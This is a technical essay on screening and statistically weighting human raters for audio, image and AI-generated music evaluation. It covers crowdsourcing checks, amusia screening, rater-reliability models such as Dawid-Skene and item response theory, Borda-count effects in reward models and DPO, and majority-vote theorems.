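When MUSHRA scores form two clusters, ITU advises analysing each cluster separately. It suggests calculating a bimodality coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, and treating values above 5/9 as a sign of more than one cluster. In a large sample, normally distributed scores give a coefficient of 1/3, while scores split evenly between 20 and 80 give 1. The coefficient can't show whether the two groups have different tastes or whether one group can't hear something the other can.

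### Screening people online

Online studies can't control the listener's room and headphones as a laboratory can, so they have to check them remotely. For speech, the current standard is ITU-T Recommendation P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). Naderi and Cutler implemented the previous edition as free software in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020).

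A worker first answers questions about language and equipment and takes a hearing test. The worker then takes an environment test, picking the better clip in each of four pairs. Someone in a noisy room will do badly, and the result expires after 30 minutes because the room may change. After a check that both earpieces work, the worker rates about a dozen clips. These include a trapping question, which anyone who is listening should get right, and a gold question, a clip whose quality the researchers already know. The software uses the ratings only if the worker passes all these checks and the scores vary enough.

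Naderi and Cutler ran the same test on five days, with different workers each time, and compared the average scores from the five runs. The runs agreed well among submissions that passed the gold question, with an intraclass correlation of 0.705, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.063 among those that failed it. The difference supports filtering but probably exaggerates its benefit. The software approved almost 89% of submissions, so the averages for the rejected ones were based on far fewer votes and would have varied more from day to day even if those workers had been just as careful. Naderi and Cutler also warn that the unequal group sizes prevent an exact estimate.

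Only eight submissions failed because of the trapping question, but such questions can still be useful. Naderi and Cutler cite earlier experiments in which people worked more carefully because trapping questions were included.

The software also looked for a headset among the devices connected to the worker's computer. It found one in 40.1% of sessions, but many headphones without a microphone don't appear in the device list. Ratings from sessions with a detected headset were no more reproducible than those from other sessions.

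*Headphone screening to facilitate web-based auditory experiments* (Woods, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) describes a listening test that checks whether people are wearing headphones. They hear three tones and pick the quietest. In one of the louder tones, the right channel is an inverted copy of the left. Over loudspeakers the two channels partly cancel, so people tend to pick that tone by mistake. Headphones prevent this by keeping the channels apart. To pass, a listener must get at least five of six trials right, which someone who is guessing does less than 2% of the time.

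*An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for headphone use based on a faint tone that listeners perceive only when each ear receives a different version of a noise. The test passed 80% of people with headphones and 20% of those with loudspeakers. Adding a second test cut the pass rate for loudspeaker users to about 7%. The result also depends on the listener's hearing, because someone who is deaf in one ear will fail with any equipment.

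### Eyesight and colour

For images and video, testers check eyesight. Fora Soft, a video software company, outlines a typical session under ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). Testers check each viewer's sharpness of sight and colour vision before the session, exclude viewers whose ratings were erratic after it, and need at least 15 valid viewers remaining. Common colour tests use plates of coloured dots that form a number, which people with red-green colour blindness can't read.

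Eye tests screen only for a minimum level of eyesight. A rater who overlooks a sixth finger in a generated portrait almost certainly has good enough eyesight to see it, and was probably looking at the face.

ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes a method for removing viewers after a test if their scores correlate poorly with the panel's average. This is hard to reconcile with ITU's guidance on audio. The practice may do little harm when everyone dislikes an obvious fault, such as a frozen picture, but when viewers' tastes differ, it removes those in the minority.

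### How many capable raters a screen removes

Every screening test misses some people who lack the capacity and excludes some who have it. Sensitivity is the share of people without the capacity whom the test excludes, and specificity is the share of people with it who pass. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 raters for amusia with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 4% of the raters are amusic (the traditional estimate, which is probably too high), 40 are amusic and 960 are not. The test excludes 36 of the 40 but also 96 of the 960, so only 27% of the 132 people it excludes are amusic.

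| Pool of 1,000 raters | Excluded in total | Excluded, lack the capacity | Excluded, have the capacity | Kept, lack the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% lack the capacity, one test | 132 | 36 | 96 | 4 |
| 4% lack it, excluded only after failing two tests | 42 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| 30% lack it, one test | 340 | 270 | 70 | 30 |

The middle row assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. They won't be if, say, a rater takes both with the same broken headphones.

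Screening out a rare condition also changes the result very little. Suppose again that 88% of raters who hear the flat notes choose clip A, while 90% of those who can't hear them choose the louder clip B. If 4% of raters can't hear them, the test raises A's share of the votes from 85% to 88%. If 30% can't, it raises A's share from 65% to 84%. A developer should therefore test whether raters can hear the specific difference they will judge, instead of testing for amusia in general, because many people without any disorder may miss that difference.

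Losing 96 capable raters costs money, and it can also bias the result if they differ from the raters who stay. People who fail because they are older, have cheap equipment or misunderstand the instructions may also like different music.

### How makers of AI music datasets choose raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited two teachers and 12 students from music conservatories to score AI-generated music for the dataset in *MusicEval*. They gave 13,740 ratings to 2,748 clips from 31 models, scoring each clip from 1 to 5 for overall musical impression and for how well it matched the text prompt.

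Liu and co-authors checked the experts' reliability in two ways in each batch. They planted several recordings of human music and voided a rater's scores if any of these received less than 3. They also played one clip twice and voided the scores of anyone whose two ratings differed too much, though they don't give the limit.

Having raters rate the same item twice catches some careless raters but not all. A rater who picks scores from 1 to 5 at random will give two scores within one point of each other 52% of the time.

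The rule about human recordings is more troubling, because a rater can break it by disliking a song. A careful listener who dislikes one human recording in ten enough to give it a 2 has a 41% chance of breaking the rule when five are planted. The rule is partly defensible, because Liu and co-authors selected the recordings carefully and told raters that a high score meant music that could pass for human work. By that definition, a low score for a real recording is partly wrong. But the scale also covers whether the melody is pleasant, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

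In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) screened raters in a way that comes closer to testing detection. They asked people to score speech, music and other sounds from 1 to 10, with separate scores for technical production quality, complexity, enjoyment and usefulness for making new content. Candidates qualified only if their production quality and complexity scores on a reference set correlated above 0.7 with experts' scores. The 158 who qualified then rated about 97,000 clips, with three ratings per clip.

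The researchers did not screen on enjoyment, so a candidate could hate everything the experts loved and still qualify. They also evened out the loudness of the clips, so Tom could not use his favourite cue. Because the rule uses a correlation, scoring high or low overall doesn't count against a rater.

Rating production quality still involves some judgement. A fan of old cassette recordings might hear the hiss as clearly as the experts do but consider it good production, and so fail the screen. The screen could also affect the enjoyment scores indirectly, if people who notice production faults enjoy faulty recordings less. Tjandra and co-authors say their raters represent the diverse opinions of the general public, but *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), the paper on a competition that used some of the data, describes the same 158 people as having audio-related backgrounds. People with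 such backgrounds may well have different tastes from the public.

### Removing people who disagree

Screening raters by what they like removes those with dissenting taste, and the remaining scores can look more certain than they should. Suppose 100 listeners all pass a pitch test, and 25 of them share Inés's love of rough singing. Those 25 give a polished human recording a 2 and a rough AI song a 4, while the other 75 give the AI song a 2. The AI song's average is 2.5. If the developer discards the ratings of everyone who scored the human recording below 3, every remaining score for the AI song is a 2, and so is the average. If the developer instead asked listeners which of two clips contained a tuning error, the test would exclude Tom and probably Dana but keep all 25 listeners who like rough singing.

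Filtering on consistency seems safer, because it doesn't require raters to like any particular thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found many ratings that such a filter might catch. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

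Their finding that filtering flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts comes from PluriHarms alone. They scored each person's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. The verdict differed from the full pool's for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Dropping half of the raters at random would probably flip some verdicts too, so the filter may not be responsible for all of the changes.

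The filter also changed the average rating, because the more consistent half rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and co-authors conclude that unfiltered data give too much influence to unstable, permissive judgements. That may be right, but raters who follow a clear rule can also score as inconsistent on their measure. Suppose two people rate a mild and a severe request about self-harm, and a mild and a severe request about hacking. One judges by topic and gives both self-harm requests 90 and both hacking requests 30. The other judges by severity and gives the mild requests 20 and the severe ones 90. The first person's inconsistency score is 0 and the second's is 1.5, which is worse than random.

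*PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, treats much of the disagreement as real differences in perspective. Predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus, which would be unlikely if raters had disagreed only at random. But some of the gain could come from learning that some raters give high scores to everything.

Defenders of filtering can reply that an unfiltered dataset isn't neutral either, because any answers that reflect no preference count equally toward the result. ITU argues similarly that a listener who can't hear the faults "cannot contribute good data". Ghafouri and co-authors add that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so catching careless workers would not be enough. They also could not predict who would be inconsistent from age, education, politics or other traits,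 which rules out an easy screen beforehand. They leave open whether filtered ratings train a better reward model, which is what developers most need to know.

These arguments support filters based on repeated questions more strongly than they support the filter behind the 18.6% figure. Ghafouri and co-authors recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. A developer who used both repeats and a detection test could remove Dana for answering at random and Tom for failing to hear the difference. Inés could pass both. The developer could also keep all three and give the less reliable raters less weight.

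## Statistical models of raters who differ in ability

A developer who wants to give unreliable raters less weight has to estimate how reliable each one is, usually without knowing the right answers. Most statistical models estimate reliability from how much raters agree with one another. How much these models can help depends on how much unreliable raters harm the results when every vote counts equally.

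### What pooled votes converge to

Suppose that a share h of raters can hear that the voice in clip B is flat, and that these raters prefer clip A with probability 0.9. The others prefer A with probability c. As votes accumulate, A's share approaches

p = 0.9h + c(1 − h)

If 4% of raters can't hear the fault and guess, while the rest choose clip A 90% of the time, the probability p that a random rater chooses A is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.884. That is less than two percentage points below the 0.9 it would be if everyone could hear the fault. If the 4% followed loudness instead and chose A only 30% of the time, p would still be 0.876.

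| Raters who hear the fault | A's share if the others guess | A's share if the others follow loudness |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 33.3% | 63.3% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% | 45% |
| 10% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing makes A's lead harder to detect but never reverses it, because A stays ahead as long as anyone hears the fault. If half as many raters hear the fault, A's lead over 50% halves, and the developer needs at least four times as many votes to distinguish it from chance.

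If raters who can't hear the fault judge by loudness, the result reverses once fewer than a third of raters can hear it. Collecting more votes then makes the wrong result more likely. If 25% hear the fault, a majority of 101 raters chooses clip B 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 raters chooses it 99.9% of the time.

Rare tone-deafness therefore has little effect on an average. The effect is large if most raters can't hear the tuning error, as may happen when it is very small, and they all rely on a proxy cue, such as loudness, that favours the wrong clip. Over many pairs, the errors may cancel out if loudness is unrelated to tuning, but they won't if one music generator always produces louder clips than its rival.

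### Borda count and average enjoyment

With more than two clips, a developer usually fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what those scores measure when raters differ in unobserved ways. They call these differences hidden context, a term that covers taste, ability and mood.

The fitted scores provably rank items by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the item to another item in the set. This ranking can differ from one based on average utility, which is how much people enjoy each item on average.

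Suppose that 60 of 100 raters hear tuning and 40 judge by loudness. Clip C is even flatter than clip B, and its loudness is between A's and B's. Each rater votes for the clip they enjoy more.

| Clip | Enjoyment of the 60 who hear tuning | Enjoyment of the other 40 | Average enjoyment | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: in tune, quiet | 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 60% |
| B: flat, loud | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 70% |
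| C: very flat, fairly loud | 0 | 6 | 2.4 | 20% |

Clip A has the highest average enjoyment and beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. But clip B beats C unanimously, which raises B's Borda count above A's. The fitted model therefore ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of raters would choose A over B, although 60% did. If the developer removed clip C, A would come first.

In this example the majority prefers the clip with the higher average enjoyment in every pair, yet the fitted ranking still puts the wrong clip first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a vote doesn't record how much the rater cares.

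The two rankings agree if individual differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. Limits on hearing violate this condition because they affect votes only on clips with tuning faults. Numerical scores would recover the average, but only if raters use the scale in the same way, which people with different sensory ranges may not do.

The theorem describes an ideal case. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, a real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to generalise to new prompts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on the damage in the ideal case. It guarantees that the Borda winner has at least this fraction of the best possible average utility:

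((2/β) × (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β)))²

Here β measures how strongly people's choices depend on differences in utility. The guarantee is 85% when β is 1 and 16% when β is 5. These are worst cases, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the votes, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks outputs by Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. In one example, raising a third answer's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

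They used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to check how often this could happen. For each question, they estimated how much different groups liked each possible answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top answer could change for 136.

Shirali and co-authors also found that if the dataset shows which votes came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for it. If every type of rater votes on every pair, DPO can recover the average preference exactly, but with more than three types it must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The team tested this on chatbot answers with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average preference rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

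In all these results, Tom's preference for loud clips counts as real enjoyment, so even a perfect estimate of average enjoyment wouldn't show which clip is in tune.

### Estimating the raters and the answers together

The classic rater model for questions with a right answer comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm estimates each rater's accuracy from provisional answers, uses those accuracies to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

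One iteration can be done by hand. Ruth, Inés and Tom listen to four clips and say whether the voice in each is out of tune. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each rater has a single accuracy rate for clips with and without faults, and that half of all clips have a fault. The full model instead estimates how common faults are and gives each rater separate rates for missed faults and false alarms.

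| Clip | Ruth | Inés | Tom | Chance of a fault, from the votes | Chance after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | No | No | No | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The algorithm starts by treating the share of "yes" votes for each clip as the probability that "yes" is the right answer. Ruth's four answers then have probabilities of 1.00, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.00 of being right, so her estimated accuracy is their average, 0.83. Inés gave the same answers and gets the same estimate. Tom's probabilities are 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and 1.00, which average 0.67.

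Next, the algorithm recalculates the probability that each clip has a fault. If clip 2 has a fault, Ruth and Inés are right and Tom is wrong, which has a probability of 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or 0.231. If it has no fault, the probability of the same three answers is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or 0.019. The chance of a fault is therefore 0.231 / (0.231 + 0.019), or 0.93. A second round raises Ruth's estimated accuracy to 0.95 and lowers Tom's to 0.53. Eventually hers reaches 1 and his reaches 0.5, and his answers no longer affect the result.

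In this small example, a majority vote would have given the same answers as the model. The model is more useful when good raters are in the minority. If Ruth's accuracy is 0.95 and two other raters each have an accuracy of 0.6, she has an 89% chance of being right when both disagree with her.

The algorithm can also fail badly. Suppose the first two columns of answers came from Tom and another person who follows loudness, and the third came from Ruth. The arithmetic would be the same, and the algorithm would estimate that Ruth was guessing. It assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so it treats two people who share a proxy cue as independent sources of evidence.

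Cultural consensus theory, which the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced in 1986, starts from a similar idea. They wanted to learn what a community believes without having an answer key. In the simplest version, each person knows the community's answer to a yes-or-no question with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses. If two people give the same answer a share m of the time, then

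2m − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Suppose Ruth and Inés agree on 86% of questions, Ruth and Tom on 59%, and Inés and Tom on 58%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.18 and 0.16. The only positive values that fit are 0.9 for Ruth, 0.8 for Inés and 0.2 for Tom.

The theory includes a check for whether the raters share one consensus. If they all draw on the same set of answers, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement. A strong second factor suggests two groups with different answers, and later versions of the theory estimate a separate answer key for each group. But "competence" here only means knowing what the group thinks, so members of a group that judges tuning by loudness can score as highly competent.

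*NUTMEG* (2025) similarly criticizes models that estimate raters' competence for treating consensus as correct and disagreement as error, which can erase valid views that are common only in a minority. It proposes a model that accounts for each rater's subpopulation and preserves systematic differences between the groups. A developer could define the groups by pitch-test results, but would first have to test the raters.

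Another approach is to expect more disagreement about some items than others. Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings*, applied this to 24,132 ratings of how smoothly smartphones ran apps in short videos. Their model predicts both the average rating of a video and the spread of honest ratings around it. Suppose someone gives a 2 to a video with an average of 4, and before seeing that rating the model considers the rater as likely to be careless as careful. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that this one is honest falls to about 0.1%. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the chance is 31%. (The calculation assumes that careless ratings centre on 3 with a standard deviation of 1.)

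This protects people with unusual tastes better than a fixed limit would. But if raters disagree about a flat voice because only some of them can hear the flatness, the model will estimate a wide spread of ratings for such clips and accept the ratings of both groups.

### Reliability in paired comparisons

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a reliability term to the Bradley-Terry model. Each rater r has a number q between 0 and 1. With probability q the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise the rater tosses a coin:

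P(rater r prefers A to B) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × ½

They also fit their model with an EM algorithm. Suppose the current scores give clip A a 90% chance of beating B, and a rater's q is 0.8. If she votes for A, the chance that she made a real judgement is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. If she votes for B, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or 44%. The algorithm averages these chances over all her votes to update her q, and weights each vote by its chance when it updates the clips' scores.

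Aczel and his co-authors tested the model on several datasets. In one, 112 people compared compressed images with an original. Fifty of them had passed tests of colour vision and of sensitivity to faint shapes, and had practised the task. The other 62 had not had this screening. The team repeatedly drew new samples of raters and checked how often the system that came first in the full data also came first in the sample.

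| Raters | Same winner, no reliability term | Same winner, with reliability term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 62 unscreened | 24.3% | 61.9% |
| All 112 | 75.1% | 99.3% |

Modelling reliability made little difference when all the raters were good, but a large difference when good and bad raters were mixed. When none of the raters had been screened, it was a poor substitute for screening. Stability alone doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, but the items included the original, uncompressed image, which provided a partial check. In the unscreened data, only the new model ranked that image first.

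Some unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. The formula can't represent them, because even a rater with the lowest possible q picks the better item half the time. In the pooled-vote example, raters who follow loudness choose clip A only 30% of the time. The model can at best give their votes no weight when they are a minority. If they make up more than two thirds of the pool, it is likely to rank clip B first and assign the lowest reliability to the raters who hear the fault.

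The model also treats reliability as continuous, which fits the data better than dividing raters into good and bad. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms, the dataset on harmful requests, varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

### Severity, discrimination and the use of scales

Raters who give scores on a scale also differ in how they use it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that in one set of aesthetic ratings, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time.

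Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can separate some of these habits from the quality of the items. In an exam, it estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Nakano and Goto, in *Using Item Response Theory to Aggregate Music Annotation Results of Multiple Annotators*, put songs in the place of students and raters in the place of questions. In the main model they used, the chance that rater j gives song i a score higher than k is

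P(score above k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_jk)))

Here θ_i is the song's quality, and b_jk is the quality at which the rater has an even chance of scoring a song above k. The rater's discrimination, a_j, is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Suppose Ruth has a discrimination of 2, Tom has 0.2, and both have a threshold of 0. For a song with a quality of 1, Ruth scores above k 88% of the time and Tom 55%. For a song with a quality of −1, the figures are 12% and 45%, so Tom's scores barely depend on the singing.

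Nakano and Goto had ten music experts score 140 solo vocal performances from 1 to 7 on six criteria, after hearing an example of each score. Nakano and Goto then compared eight versions of the model by how well each predicted ratings not used to fit it. The same version was best for all six criteria. It gave each rater a separate discrimination, starting point and step size, with equal steps between scores. Its advantage over the best version that treated raters as identical was largest for pitch and smallest for pronunciation.

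That result fits the singing teachers' wide disagreement about intonation. It doesn't show that some of Nakano and Goto's experts heard pitch poorly, because the study compared their scores only with one another and had no measurements of the actual notes.

A simpler model focuses on severity, the habit of giving low scores to everything. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including AI systems and human writers. In the model, the log-odds that a summary gets a score of k, as opposed to k − 1, are

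quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for k

If the other terms add up to 1, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 gives the higher of the two scores 82% of the time, and a harsh rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time.

The correction changed the ranking. By average score, T5 was the best AI system, above the human-written summaries but below summaries that copied an article's first three sentences. After the correction, two systems that OpenAI had trained with RLHF ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that harsh raters had scored one of these two systems.

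Their result is a reason to be careful with raw averages, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is right. They fitted a separate model to each system because a joint model of all the systems didn't work with these data, so the same rater could count as severe towards one system and lenient towards another. If a rater gave a system low scores because she noticed real faults in it, the correction for severity might have removed the effect of those faults. They call the work a proof of concept.

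Any such correction also needs raters whose work overlaps. If only harsh raters score one system and only lenient raters score another, nobody can tell from the scores whether the first system is worse. Correcting for severity wouldn't help with Tom either, because he gives higher scores only to clips with faults he can't hear, while a lenient rater gives every clip a higher score. To represent that difference, a model needs a discrimination term that varies by rater, and this model gives all raters the same discrimination.

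In *CrowdRMLE*, Fotio Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala (2026) estimate how much each rater of images or videos overuses or underuses each score. A rater who uses only "poor" and "good" may have a normal average and be perfectly consistent, so measures of severity and consistency would not detect this habit.

Their method also reduces the influence of rare scores, because it assumes that these are mostly accidents. Suppose 60 people give a clip 30 fives, 27 fours and 3 ones. The formula lowers the estimated share of ones from 5% to 1.3%. This is an improvement if those three people clicked the wrong button, but if they were the only ones who heard a fault, it removes most of the evidence of that fault.

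### The ceiling on correlation

Noise from raters also limits how well any automatic judge can appear to perform. Developers often test such a judge by correlating its scores with average human ratings, but those averages contain random error that no judge could predict. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a formula for the highest correlation that a perfect predictor of the expected ratings could achieve:

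ceiling = √((variance of the clips' averages − noise in the averages) / variance of the clips' averages)

Suppose the averages have a variance of 0.5, the ratings of any one clip have a variance of 1, and each clip has five ratings. The noise in each average is then 1/5, or 0.2, and the ceiling is √(0.3 / 0.5), or 0.77. With 20 ratings per clip, the noise falls to 0.05, the variance of the averages falls to 0.35, and the ceiling rises to 0.93.

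The square of the ceiling is the expected correlation between two similar panels that rate the same items. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into halves. The predicted and actual correlations between the halves were both 0.80 in a dataset on speech quality, and both about 0.50 in one on the emotional intensity of music.

The ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from the automatic judge or from noise in the human ratings. One speech-quality model's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings overall, but only 0.39 for recordings with short bursts of distortion. The ceiling for those recordings was 0.70, so noisy ratings explain only part of the drop.

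The ceiling can be high even when the raters measured the wrong thing. If everyone judges singing by loudness, the ratings will be consistent and the ceiling will be close to 1. Loudness is a property of the clip, so the formula counts it as signal. An automatic judge that measured only loudness could reach the ceiling without being able to detect a flat note.

### Incapacity or taste

All these models infer something about raters from patterns in their answers, but different causes can produce the same pattern, such as an even split of votes between two clips. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses how much a developer can learn from votes that don't record who cast them.

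| What is behind the 50–50 vote | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with an earlier vote | Raters who choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous votes look the same in all three cases, so a developer can't determine which case is true from any number of them. Asking the same people again identifies the stable disagreement, and allowing a "no preference" answer identifies the missing preferences. Saravanan and co-authors prove that measuring everything in the table requires both methods.

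People don't always use a "no preference" button as the theory assumes. In the aesthetic ratings from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual raters called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Some of the raters who often called ties may have been unable to see those differences.

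Repeated votes can't show whether raters disagree because some lack the perceptual capacity or because their tastes differ. Suppose a third of raters hear the flat notes in B and choose A 90% of the time, while the rest follow loudness and choose A 30% of the time. The vote splits evenly. Two different raters disagree half the time, but a rater who votes again contradicts their earlier vote only 34% of the time. This gap shows that raters differ consistently, but it would be the same if everyone heard the flat notes and two thirds of the raters liked them.

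Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants without assumptions about how the person makes decisions. Tom's vote for clip B could mean that he likes flat singing and chooses well, that he likes accurate singing but can't hear the fault, or that he always picks the clip he likes less. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the wrong explanations are at least as simple as the right one.

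If a rater model allows negative reliability, it can represent people who usually choose the worse clip. But reversing the sign of every clip's score and every rater's reliability leaves all the predicted votes the same. The model can therefore identify two opposing groups of raters, but the votes don't determine which group is right. Software usually resolves this by assuming that most raters are reliable, an assumption that fails when most people miss the fault.

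*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that rankings of three or more answers are enough to identify the different types of preference among raters. If each rater makes only a limited number of choices between two answers, even an infinite number of raters isn't enough. But identifying the types doesn't explain them, and small panels may not reveal them at all. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of ratings by professional designers, each group of five had one member who consistently disagreed with the others. The analysis found no sign of factions, but in a group of five, a faction of one would look the same as an unreliable rater.

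A developer can learn more by choosing pairs in which the worse option has more of the proxy cue. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), a choice theory paper, describes people who rule out the options they can recognise as worse and then pick the most eye-catching of the rest. Suppose a tester makes four versions of a song, each flatter and louder than the last. Someone who hears every difference will pick the first version. Someone who can rule out only the flattest will pick the third, and Tom will pick the fourth. If the most accurate version were also the loudest, they would all pick it, and the tester would learn nothing about what each of them can hear.

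That method assumes that everyone prefers accurate singing, so Inés could still look like Tom. The tester can avoid this assumption by asking questions with known answers, such as which of two equally loud clips has the flat voice. Suppose half of all raters can hear the fault, and the preferences are the same as before. Only 12.5% of those who vote for clip B can hear it. Suppose also that hearers answer each detection question correctly 95% of the time and the others guess. A person who votes for B and then gets five questions right has a 78% chance of being able to hear the fault.

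The results also show which of two consensus groups can hear the fault, so the developer no longer has to assume that the larger one can. The developer can estimate preferences separately for people who pass and people who fail, and decide later how much weight to give each group's votes. Stable disagreement among those who pass is much more likely to be a matter of taste, although some of them may still, like Paul, lack expertise.

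## Ways of combining ratings from unequal judges

A developer who knows roughly which raters can hear a fault still has to combine all the raters' votes into a verdict on each item. The simplest way is to count every vote equally. Other methods weight votes by each rater's accuracy, use raters' predictions of one another's answers, or calculate separate verdicts for different groups of raters.

### Majority vote

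The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a basic version in which a group chooses between two options by majority, one option is right, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability. Larger groups are more likely to be right if that probability is above one half, and more likely to be wrong if it is below.

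| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. The theorems can therefore apply to whether a voice is in tune, but not to which of two songs people should like. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises.

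Most developers collect only a few votes per item. If they draw three raters per item from a pool in which 4% are amusic, about 11.5% of items get at least one amusic rater, but only about 0.5% get an amusic majority. An amusic rater can also decide the result when the other two disagree. If each of those two raters prefers clip A 90% of the time, an amusic rater casts the deciding vote on about 2% of items.

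The risk is much greater when the fault is very small. If 30% of the pool can't hear it, those raters form a majority on 22% of three-person panels and 10% of nine-person panels. If 60% can't hear it, enlarging the panel from three to nine raises that share from 65% to 73%.

### Weighting judges by accuracy

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members have the same goal but may differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, state the conditions for the best rule. If the judges are independent and each option is equally likely to be right beforehand, the group should give a judge who is right with probability p the weight

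w = log(p / (1 − p))

and choose the option with the larger total.

The formula follows from multiplying odds. A vote from a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of that option by 9. A vote from one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5, so five such votes multiply them by about 7.6. The better judge therefore outvotes five weaker judges who disagree, but with only a 54% chance of being right. A sixth would reverse the result. A guesser's vote multiplies the odds by 1 and gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is good evidence for the other option.

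A group shouldn't always defer to its best member. According to *Are Two Better Than One*, a majority of three judges does better than the best of them alone if any two of their weights add up to more than the third. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time should therefore overrule one who is right 80%, but not one who is right 90%.

Setting the weights requires knowing each judge's accuracy, an assumption that Berend and Sapir call "very restrictive" in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. A developer can estimate accuracy from detection tests or, less safely, from how often raters agree.

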